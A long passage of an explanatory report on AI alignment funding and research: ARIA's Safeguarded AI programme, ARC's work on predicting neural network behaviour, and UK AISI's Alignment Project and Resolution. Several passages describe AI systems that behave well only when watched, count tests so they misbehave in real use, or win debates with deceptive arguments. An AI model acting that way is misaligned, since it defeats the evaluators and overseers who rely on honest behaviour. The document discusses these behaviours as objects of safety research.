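Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. The capabilities of every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations, as had results from tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway, so ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. It hadn't occurred to him that he could call off the selection so close to the deadline until ARIA's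 chief technology officer suggested stopping it at once, and the chief executive agreed.

Few public funders could have moved so quickly, and if Dalrymple was right about AI progress, ARIA avoided wasting £18m. A 2025 benchmark that ARIA later cited partly supports his view. Models with no special training for the task wrote programs and proofs that the programs met their specifications for 82 per cent of the problems in the language Dafny and 27 per cent of those in Lean. But people who had spent months preparing to found the new organisation learned that ARIA could drop a major part of a programme after a couple of conversations.

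ARIA moved the £18m to the scaffolding, which it now calls "tooling". Dalrymple wanted to use the mathematics for much more than controlling physical machines, including checking software and hardware and making groups of AI agents easier to audit. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. He also expected AI companies to train models on the new tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. He called this a win-win, because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. The training would also make the models more capable in general, which is in some tension with the programme's safety aim.

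The applications area changed next, in early 2026, when ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems and shifted the money towards cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. In one existing project, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where safeguarded AI could help.

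ARIA's explanation for dropping the second round was more troubling than its explanation for cancelling the machine-learning grant. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to give customers access to powerful AI than an ordinary chat interface. This would do little good if people could get the same AI without it, so the plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA said that events had proved this assumption false.

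Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director. Her May 2026 thesis gives another reason for the new direction. ARIA now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, so it is trying to make society more resilient instead.

### Verified software

Ammann argues that AI agents can write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants AI to produce proofs along with the code, and expects checking to fall behind in engineering and science too. Much of the tooling money is therefore for software that large numbers of AI agents can use at once. For example, the agents would store their work in a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof.

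The mathematics has hardly changed. Ammann still wants a reference definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates, and still compares it to Codd's work on databases. If anything, she now asks for more, because the languages should cover systems with infinitely many possible states and handle both probabilities people can estimate and uncertainties they can't. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A theorist who joined in 2024 could continue much the same work, although AI agents would now be the main users of the results.

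In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for cybersecurity, and the new jobs are for people who build and attack software rather than for mathematicians. Three to six teams would each get about £2.5m to £3.5m to build verified software, and one team would get £2m to £3m to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders would spend six weeks writing a piece of software and proving it correct, the attackers would spend a week trying to break it, and the builders would spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target.

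One of ARIA's examples is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. A team might verify the code that reads incoming messages and decides whether to let someone in. A proof would cover every message an attacker could send, far more than tests could try. The proof can't stop someone from stealing a password or tricking an employee, and it shows only that the code meets its specification, which may be flawed, so ARIA is also paying people to act as attackers.

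There is good evidence that proofs can make software more secure. HACMS, an American military research programme, used them to harden the control systems of real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and those systems withstood determined attackers. But proofs have taken a lot of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or around 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that labour.

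A typical building team has two to four people, and ARIA expects it to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. Over seven cycles, that would come to up to £1.4m, nearly half of a £3m award. One small team could therefore receive as much as ARIA budgeted for the entire first year of theory.

Some theory grant-holders could apply, particularly those who work on verification. But ARIA wants teams that know security and systems engineering as well as formal methods, and that use AI heavily. It won't fund projects that only build tools, and more than half of the work must normally take place in the UK. A category theorist would probably need to join somebody else's team.

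It isn't clear whether anyone has the money yet. ARIA planned to tell the first winners by 31 July and start the projects on 1 September, but its *Funded projects* listed no cybersecurity teams in September, and ARIA does not appear to have announced any by early December. ARIA first said it would review later applications roughly monthly, but by August it was reviewing them quarterly and warning that it might make no awards in some rounds. Some teams may have started without an announcement, or ARIA may be struggling to find people with such an unusual mix of skills. Funding was still open on 2 December, according to ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, but all projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts in January will have only about 11 months.

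### What the changes meant for theorists

ARIA treated the theorists better than applicants for the machine-learning grant. When Ammann took over, ARIA said that contracts, funding and objectives in the tooling area would stay the same. The theorists' first grants ran until September 2025. A year later, ARIA marked 11 of the first 18 theory projects on its list as active and seven as closed, so at least half of all 22 projects seem to have continued past the first deadline.

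The closed projects include Kammar's and Kosoy's. Projects also close when they finish, so this doesn't necessarily mean that ARIA was unhappy with them. ARIA had always intended to narrow the work after a year of exploration. It budgeted £1.9m for the second year, just over half of what it had offered for the first.

Ammann doesn't say how much of the extra £18m went to theory, which was a small part of the programme from the beginning. Tooling also includes the software platform and interface, for which ARIA offered £14.2m in February 2025, and research on social and political questions, for which it offered £3.4m.

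| Part of the programme | What ARIA offered | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year, about £1.9m planned for the second | 22 projects, some finished; call closed |
| Software platform and interface | £14.2m | Call closed |
| Social and political questions | £3.4m | Call closed |
| Machine learning | £18m | Cancelled; money moved to tooling |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | Still open to building teams |

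The two years of theory funding total £5.4m, about 9 per cent of the £59m. Theorists may also have received some of the £18m, but a mathematician who hears about the programme today can't apply for any of this money. In May 2026 ARIA described tooling as fully funded, with money left only for applications.

It is also debatable how much of the programme is still about alignment. The proofs in the gatekeeper plan would have been about what an AI system does, whereas many of those in the new plan will be about software that an AI system has written. A proof that a firewall is secure doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it would try to escape human control. The programme set out to contain badly aligned AI, but it now depends partly on other people's success in aligning it. Ammann says that the new approach doesn't require anyone to trust AI agents blindly, but that how much they can help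 depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Still, ARIA hasn't abandoned the original idea. Ammann's list of possible later applications includes a main controller with a monitor and a certified backup, which is the gatekeeper on a smaller scale. The languages still have to represent neural networks. Part of the tooling is meant to help a few people direct and audit the work of many AI agents, which is close to scalable oversight. And if AI makes cyberattacks much easier, secure software will protect people from both criminals and misaligned AI systems. These are good reasons to fund the work, but alignment used to be the main purpose of the mathematics and is now one of several.

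ARIA has also moved Safeguarded AI from one of its broad themes to another. The programme belonged to "Mathematics for Safe AI" until at least June 2026, but by August ARIA had placed it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere". That theme also offers separate initial grants of up to £500,000, but the first 11 projects ARIA describes there are about verifying physical things, for example with DNA signatures or markers inside machine parts. They are unlikely to employ many alignment theorists.

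Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Ammann is still deciding how to maintain the open-source tools after that, and whether to hold another call in 2027 for applications projects. She doesn't mention another call for theorists.

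## The Alignment Research Center: how a small institute hires theorists

ARC hires theorists away from their subjects to work on one problem, predicting what a neural network will do from the numbers inside it, whereas ARIA mostly paid academics to apply mathematics they already knew to AI safety. ARC's researchers have included a set theorist, a number theorist and a statistical physicist, and it doesn't require experience in alignment. It is still very small, with five full-time researchers in September 2026, up from three in 2023.

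### From three researchers to five

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. According to Give Freely, a website that summarises charities' tax filings, the whole organisation had eight employees in 2022. ARC advertised for theorists in June 2023 and kept applications open until at least the end of August. It paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of that year.

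Christiano then worked mainly for the US government, and gives his former post as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He must have started before January 2025, because the OpenAI Foundation describes his government experience as spanning two administrations. Jacob Hilton, another of the three permanent theorists of 2023, led ARC's research while Christiano was away. Christiano was still a senior author of a paper ARC published in May 2026, three months before he announced his return.

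ARC was advertising for researchers again by 18 November 2025. On that day, six of its people published *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), the main statement of its current programme. Six is a rough headcount for ARC at that date, though one of them, Michael Winer, was also a postdoctoral researcher in physics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

| Date | Theorists at ARC |
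|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2 |
| June 2023 | 3 permanent, up to 3 temporary |
| November 2025 | 6 authors of the programme statement, not all necessarily full-time |
| September 2026 | 5 full-time |

On 20 September 2026, the Alignment Research Center's team page listed Christiano, Hilton, Winer, Victor Lecomte and Wilson Wu as full-time researchers, and one person in operations. Eric Neyman and George Robinson, who co-wrote the November 2025 statement, were not listed. So even with Christiano back, the team was no larger than it had been ten months earlier.

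In August Christiano predicted that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the next few months. He was first hiring a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of research, and planned another hiring round for researchers after that. ARC does not appear to have announced any new researchers by early December. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because most new staff spend about ten weeks as visitors first, and anyone who arrived in late September would only just have finished. Christiano also has less time for recruiting than a full-time director would, because he still advises CAISI one day a week and has a new role on OpenAI's board.

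### Predicting a network without running it

ARC wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic, even when the rate is too low to measure by running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes. Even one catastrophe in a million uses would be far too many for a model that billions of people use every day.

Someone who knew how the model worked might be able to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe with far fewer runs than sampling requires. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent, the catastrophe happens on one input in 10^18. Confirming this by counting catastrophes would take about 10^18 runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The difficulty is showing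 that the conditions are independent.

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for a prediction of a network's behaviour deduced from its internal structure instead of from running the network on samples. A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference.

Suppose the neuron has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Its weights are 3 and 4, so it computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the neuron's average output.

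A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance here is 3² + 4² = 25. The sum therefore behaves exactly like 5Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The average of max(0, Z) is the integral of z × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/√(2π). The neuron's average output is therefore

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Suppose someone instead estimates the average from 100 random inputs. The neuron outputs 0 half the time, so its average squared output is half of 25, or 12.5. The variance of the output is 12.5 − 1.995² ≈ 8.52, and its standard deviation is about 2.92. Averaging 100 samples divides this by √100, so the typical error is about 0.29. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 85,000 samples, while the deduction gave the exact answer without any.

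The average output is harder to work out when neurons feed into other neurons. Suppose a second neuron has weights 4 and 3, and a third outputs the first's output minus the second's if the difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The first two neurons have the same average output, so the difference averages zero, but the third neuron's average output also depends on how widely the difference varies. If the first two were independent, the difference would have variance 2 × 8.52 ≈ 17.04, and the formula for a Gaussian would give an average output of about 1.65.

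The true answer is 0.28. The first two neurons respond to nearly the same inputs, so they rise and fall together, and most of the variation cancels out. Accounting for their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, reduces the variance of the difference to 0.94 and the estimate to 0.39. That is much closer but still wrong, because the difference no longer follows a bell curve.

ARC corrects for this with cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants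 from those of the layer before.

A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. Nobody can track them all for long, so the researchers have to prove which ones they can safely ignore. The covariance between two different neurons in a random network tends to shrink as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) does not. So an approximation that works well for pairs of different neurons fails when the same neuron appears twice.

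Wu and colleagues analysed the errors mathematically and found two adjustments that fix this. When they removed the adjustments as a test, the algorithm's error no longer fell as the networks got wider. The proofs clearly improved the algorithm in this case, though a good programmer might eventually have found the same adjustments by trial and error.

### Two bets

Christiano has made two bets: that good explanations of trained networks exist, and that computers can find them with a practical amount of computation. ARC has tried to turn both into mathematical statements.

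ARC calls the first the matching sampling principle. Every type of network should have a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling and takes about the same time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation isn't much larger than the network itself. ARC only requires the estimator to match sampling because some networks contain parts that are effectively random and leave nothing to explain. It expects that an estimator that meets this standard would be much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

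*Competing with sampling* defends the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Simple reasoning suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but it does so 49 per cent of the time. Sampling would reveal the discrepancy after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can describe. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs. Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them.

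This statement has an obvious loophole, because the "explanation" could just contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for a large family of questions about the network and averaging the estimator's score over randomly chosen questions. Much of a theorist's work at ARC is this kind of repair. One person proposes a definition, another finds a way to satisfy it that misses the point, and they try again.

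ARC still lacks an important definition, a formal account of what "mechanistic" means. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) warns readers that they won't fully grasp the concept from his description. His working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator predicts that a network will output 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Under this rule, the estimator may correct its estimate for those hundred inputs only. This restriction makes sense if the network might be behaving well only while people are watching, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

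The second bet is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than training the network. ARC imagines a program that runs alongside training, detects each piece of structure as it forms, and adds a corresponding piece to the explanation. If that works, explaining a model would roughly double the compute needed to make it, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The explanation might be as large as the model and make no sense to people, but that doesn't matter for ARC's purposes because another program would process it. Most researchers who study the insides of networks want people to understand at least part of what they find, so their skills overlap with ARC's less than the similar subject matter suggests.

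### What ARC has achieved

ARC has made clear progress on untrained networks. In November 2025 it reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random constraints. It had also sketched a proof for random networks, and Wu and colleagues completed that proof in May 2026.

They proved that for wide networks with random weights, their method can reach a given accuracy with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem applies when the number of layers is fixed, the neurons apply polynomial functions and the required accuracy is high. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times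 better. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues used their algorithm to estimate the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much computing as it takes to run 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computing would almost always have produced no such events and given an estimate of zero.

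However, the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, which can't deceive anyone because they haven't learned to do anything. Wu and colleagues did use it to train a very small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They list trained networks, very deep networks and real-world data among the open problems.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows how far ARC is from fully understanding large networks. ARC trained a collection of tiny networks on simple algorithmic tasks and tried to understand them completely. The largest one it more or less understands has 32 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Despite substantial effort, it has not managed to do the same for a network with 432. The most capable AI models have trillions. The comparison is a little unfair, since ARC ultimately wants computers to find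 the explanations, but it would be easier to believe in an automatic method if people could already explain a few more networks by hand.

Besides a method that works on large trained networks, Winer's plan requires a way to describe the inputs that real users send and a precise mathematical function that scores how good a model's behaviour is. With all three, ARC could train the model to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe. If the central idea holds up, theorists would have years of work to do.

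ARC has been open about objections to its research agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (May 2025) recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on finding explanations and on two ways of using them. Winer says that much of what ARC now considers central came after those posts, so some of the objections may no longer apply. This change also means that someone who learned the agenda in early 2025 would have had to relearn much of it a year later.

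### How theorists get in

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes visiting researchers year-round, usually for ten weeks, and most of its staff began that way. ARC will also hire people directly, but the requirements are much higher. It looks for a strong theoretical background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and treats machine learning experience as a bonus.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of a two-week visit, shows how informally hiring can begin. The physicist met Winer at a workshop, found they had mutual acquaintances, and took him to dinner when he came to Yale to give a talk. Winer suggested a visit. In Berkeley, ARC provided small research problems suited to someone trained in statistical physics, and the work was mostly arguing about combinatorics with colleagues at a whiteboard. The physicist compared ARC to a university computer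 science lab, except that it shares a building with 15 to 20 other AI safety organisations and the meals are free.

Newcomers without such contacts can apply through MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with research mentors. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows need the mathematical maturity of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science. They work in ARC's office and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. ARC also requires them to be potentially interested in joining full-time by September 2027, so it clearly uses the fellowship to recruit.

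The required level is lower than one might expect, given that most of ARC's researchers have doctorates. A strong undergraduate could follow the two-neuron calculation above, but would need to learn a lot before proving a theorem about cumulants of every order. ARC seems to choose people for how quickly they learn. An earlier version of MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* also required applicants to do productive research without a formally stated problem. ARC now only prefers this, perhaps because the matching sampling principle has produced so many well-defined problems.

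Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, the study of infinite collections. Lecomte worked on computational complexity at Stanford, Robinson on algebraic number theory at Oxford, and Winer on the statistical physics of magnets and glasses. Neyman's doctoral research at Columbia was on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which concerns how to combine and reward forecasts. None of these subjects is about alignment, and number theory seems hardly relevant to it.

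Some of ARC's theorists knew AI or ARC well before they got a permanent job there. Hilton had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Wu had already tried other mathematical approaches to understanding networks, including singular learning theory. Neyman had interned at ARC in 2022. Robinson and Lecomte are better evidence that a pure theorist can move straight into the field, since they seem to have come to ARC more or less directly from their doctorates.

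ARC's most recent published pay range appears to be the $150,000 to $400,000 it gave in 2023. According to Give Freely, Mark Xu, one of ARC's first two researchers, received $365,792 in 2022, near the top of that range, and Christiano received nothing. Few mathematicians in their twenties or thirties could earn as much as Xu did at a university, so ARC can compete for people who would otherwise go into finance or join an AI company.

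### A few places a year

At least six people who weren't permanent staff in June 2023 have since held research posts of some kind at ARC, or about two a year. They are Lecomte, Wu, Winer, Neyman, Robinson and Matolcsi. Only Lecomte, Wu and Winer were still on the team page in September 2026, and Xu had gone too. With so few people, the departures may have ordinary personal explanations, but a permanent job at ARC may not last very long.

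Robinson is now independent and wants to lead a group in London working on ARC's agenda. He may have to set up his own group to continue the research outside ARC, which suggests that the experience is specialised. The underlying mathematics transfers more easily, since physicists and statisticians have long used cumulants.

Outsiders can do some of the work. Winer says the research is easy to divide among academics because each community already understands a class of functions. One person could extend the method to the type of network behind chatbots, another could study Turing machines, and a third could take a problem from condensed matter physics. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. If this succeeds, ARC will receive contributions from many more mathematicians than it ever employs.

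ARC could probably afford several more researchers if it found ones it wanted. According to Grantable, a website about charitable funders, ARC's assets halved to $3.7m in 2024, but a single $4.5m grant it made that year more than accounts for the fall. At the 2023 rates, five researchers would cost $0.75m to $2m a year in salaries. ARC has also received money from UK AISI's Alignment Project, which paid for the work on random networks. Christiano's leadership and donors' growing worry about AI would presumably help it raise more.

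The bigger risk for anyone thinking of applying is that the research may fail. Christiano thinks ARC could find out between February and August 2027 if its approach doesn't work. He also expects AI to change quickly. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A number theorist who visits ARC in the spring of 2027 could be deciding whether to take a permanent job while ARC is learning whether its method can work.

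## The UK Alignment Project and Resolution, the nonprofit its team helped found

Whereas ARC hires a few theorists to work on one idea, UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, spread its money over 60 projects in subjects from mathematics to cognitive science. Within a year of its launch in July 2025, several people who ran it had left to help found Resolution, whose first grant is about four times the size of the whole fund. The fund paid researchers to work wherever they were, but Resolution employs them itself and wants many of them in Berkeley. Some of Resolution's posts aren't really new, because the people in them did similar work at UK AISI or Timaeus before.

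### A fund for underrated subjects

The Alignment Project began with a little over £15m, a lot for the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work, had put about $12m into technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By early 2026 new backers had added £12m, as UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6m of the £27m total, about a fifth.

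UK AISI and 15 other organisations back the fund, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. ARIA is also a backer, so a theorist who applied to both British programmes was applying to sources of money that partly overlapped.

UK AISI deliberately chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its agenda runs roughly from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical, with separate questions for each discipline, so an economist or a complexity theorist could find problems in familiar language without first learning the debates in alignment research.

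Two of the fund's expert advisers, the theoretical computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised it for seeking provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason was that a solution to alignment has to be "robust to optimization pressure". Training optimizes strongly for reward, so it may well exploit a hole in a safety method even if a tester would never find it. The fund was never purely for theory, though, as its advisers also included a psychologist and the head of an organisation that does mostly experimental work.

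Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m and averaged about £450,000. The fund could also provide cloud computing and an alignment researcher from UK AISI to advise grantees throughout the project. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, has said its grant will pay for five full-time researchers for two years. That project is experimental, but a theory grant of the same size should pay for at least as many people, since theorists need less computing.

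The terms suited people who already had an institution's support. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) required applicants to be based at a university, nonprofit or company, whereas ARIA had also funded independent researchers. UK AISI planned to pay monthly in arrears, after grant-holders reported on their milestones. A two-person nonprofit might struggle to cover a month of a postdoctoral researcher's salary while it waited for the money, which a university can do easily.

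The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60. Shortlisted applicants were due to spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, who could help a mathematician new to alignment explain how a theorem might make an AI system safer.

### What the grants pay for

UK AISI describes the 60 projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. These seven show the range:

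| Project | Who leads it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy, Stanford | Mathematical |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Mathematical economics |
| Predicting networks with random weights | ARC | Mathematical, with experiments |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Stanford | Probably mainly statistical theory |
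| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Physics-based theory and large experiments |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | Mostly designing and training a system |
| Test awareness | ELLIS Institute | Experimental |

Four of the seven look mainly mathematical, but the seven may not be representative of all 60 because UK AISI and the universities chose which projects to publicise. Even if only a quarter of the 60 were mathematical, that would be 15 grants, not far below the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list.

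Van Roy's project is the closest to alignment theory as the field usually understands it. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, it will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Duchi's project, which also involves Van Roy, studies what data would make AI agents reflect people's honest preferences.

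Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect what people do. One of their topics is "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers and what it forgets. Suppose that evaluators give a system 99 tests and then put it to real use, and that all 100 situations look the same. A system that remembers the tests can behave well 99 times and misbehave on the hundredth. A system that forgets each situation when it ends can't count, so as far as it knows, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the current situation is real. If it gains G by misbehaving in real use and loses L by misbehaving in a test, its expected gain from misbehaving is

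G/100 − 99L/100,

which is positive only if G is more than 99 times L. Designers could therefore deter a badly aligned system by making it forget, without changing what it wants.

This toy calculation fails if the system can recognise a test by some small detail. The ELLIS Institute is using its grant to study whether models can do that. An economist's theorem about forgetful systems is much more useful if experimenters find that tests can be made to look real, which is a good reason to pay for both kinds of research from one fund.

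Silverstein and Ganguli work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. Existing optimisers produce good models, but nobody can predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague used the physics of energy-conserving systems to design an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether this still works at a meaningful scale and whether researchers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions.

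LawZero's project is mostly engineering, although it borrows an idea from complexity theory. One part of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The field is small enough that Bengio, who founded LawZero, is also one of the fund's expert advisers.

### A theorem about debate

Debate is the clearest example of what UK AISI wanted from complexity theorists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their theorem on prover-estimator debate shortly before the fund opened, and in its agenda the fund asked applicants to improve on it. The theorem addresses the trick that beat Beth Barnes's human debaters, a false argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

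Suppose one AI system, the prover, defends an answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. A human judge can check any step but doesn't have time to check them all. In an ordinary debate, the honest opponent has to point to the wrong step. If neither system can find it, the opponent can only guess and will lose 999 times out of 1,000.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent is called the estimator, and it doesn't have to point to anything. It states how likely each step is to be right. Here it can give every step 99.9 per cent. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is

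0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The estimator has given the judge a reason to doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. The prover may challenge the estimate for any step, and the debate then turns to that step, which the prover breaks into smaller ones if the judge can't check it directly. But a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't choose a good challenge. A step it picks at random will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, as the estimator said, so confusing the estimator no longer helps a prover that can't find the flaw either.

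The same method can defeat an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but the estimator can't determine this and still gives each one a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. The conclusion again gets only 37 per cent. The prover can win a challenge on any step, but each win raises the estimate for that step by only a tenth of a percentage point.

For this reason the theorem assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument from 1,000 independent pieces of evidence is stable if the conclusion needs only 900 of them. If each piece has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, one will fail on average, and the chance that more than 100 fail is practically zero. A long chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary, as in many mathematical proofs, isn't stable unless the estimator can recognise good steps with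 great confidence.

The theorem's guarantee that the prover is usually right also depends on the judge being right about the smallest claims. A theorist with a grant might look for a weaker stability condition that covers more real arguments. Most of that work is finding a definition weak enough to include the arguments people care about but strong enough to keep the liar from winning again.

Experiments can't yet replace this kind of work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. He takes this as a sign that experiments on current models don't show how debates between superintelligent systems would go.

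### No second round in 2026

When UK AISI announced its 60 winners, it promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

The most obvious possible reason is that the people who ran the fund had left. Besides Irving, UK AISI lost Jacob Pfau from the alignment team and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. All three co-founded Resolution and announced it in June, when UK AISI should have been preparing to take applications. Running the fund takes a lot of experts' time, because it gives each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor and offers each winner an adviser.

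This evidence is only circumstantial. UK AISI may have lacked the money for another round, or it may have wanted to see what the first 60 projects achieved, and an outsider could not tell which.

In an interview recorded on 29 June 2026, Irving said he left for family reasons, because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States and he can do his work only in London or the Bay Area. He still seems to have faith in government. In the same interview, he said many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, where there are fewer people like them and each one would make more difference.

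It is unclear how many alignment researchers UK AISI still has. When Resolution launched, it said that more researchers from the alignment team were joining its three founders. In the interview, Irving described David Africa's work at UK AISI, and MATS's *David Demitri Africa* lists him as a research scientist at Resolution, so at least four people have moved. UK AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, so it can continue plenty of other research. But the researchers it lost were senior, and Irving said that UK AISI finds strong junior people much more easily than senior ones.

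The existing first-round projects should be able to continue, since the change of plan concerns the next round. The five ELLIS researchers, for example, have funding until about early 2028. Grant-holders may have lost some expert advice, because at least some of the people who were supposed to provide it now work for Resolution. Those experts might still help informally, as Resolution wants to collaborate with other organisations and publish most of its work.

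A theorist who missed the first round has no obvious alternative at UK AISI. Its Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The fund was mostly for research on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. It welcomed other topics, but a proposal about stability conditions in debate would have looked out of place. The academic programmes that UK AISI says it expects to run could be more suitable, depending on who designs them.

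### From Sequent to Resolution

The founders first called their organisation Sequent, then discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification start-up under the same name about a month earlier. Two weeks after the nonprofit's launch, Irving announced its new name and first hiring round in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

The name "Resolution" refers to two pieces of mathematics. In logic, resolution is a basic method of generating proofs, which suits the founders from UK AISI, who work on proofs about scalable oversight. In geometry, the resolution of singularities turns a shape with sharp points or crossings into a smooth one that is easier to analyse. This suits the founders from Timaeus, because singular learning theory depends on it.

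Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus: Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. They study the shape of the set of good solutions that a model could learn. Two models can be perfect at the same setting but differ in how many nearby settings are almost perfect. For example, if a model has only one adjustable number, w, and its error is w², the error is below one in a million when w is between −0.001 and 0.001. If the error is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere between about −0.032 and 0.032, a range about 32 times as wide.

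The local learning coefficient measures this difference. If the largest acceptable error is ε, the width of the range is proportional to ε^(1/2) for the first model and ε^(1/4) for the second, and these exponents are the coefficients. In the idealised learning that the theory describes, a model is more likely to reach the solution with the lower coefficient when two solutions are equally accurate. The abrupt changes that researchers look for during training may be switches from one kind of solution to another, for example from memorising answers to following a rule.

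In a real network, the good solutions form a complicated shape in a space with billions of dimensions, and researchers can only estimate the coefficient. Resolution describes Timaeus's agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory to practical applications at that scale. The mathematics Timaeus uses has almost nothing in common with the debate theorem. Resolution has brought the two groups into one organisation, but a theorist from one couldn't easily do the other's work.

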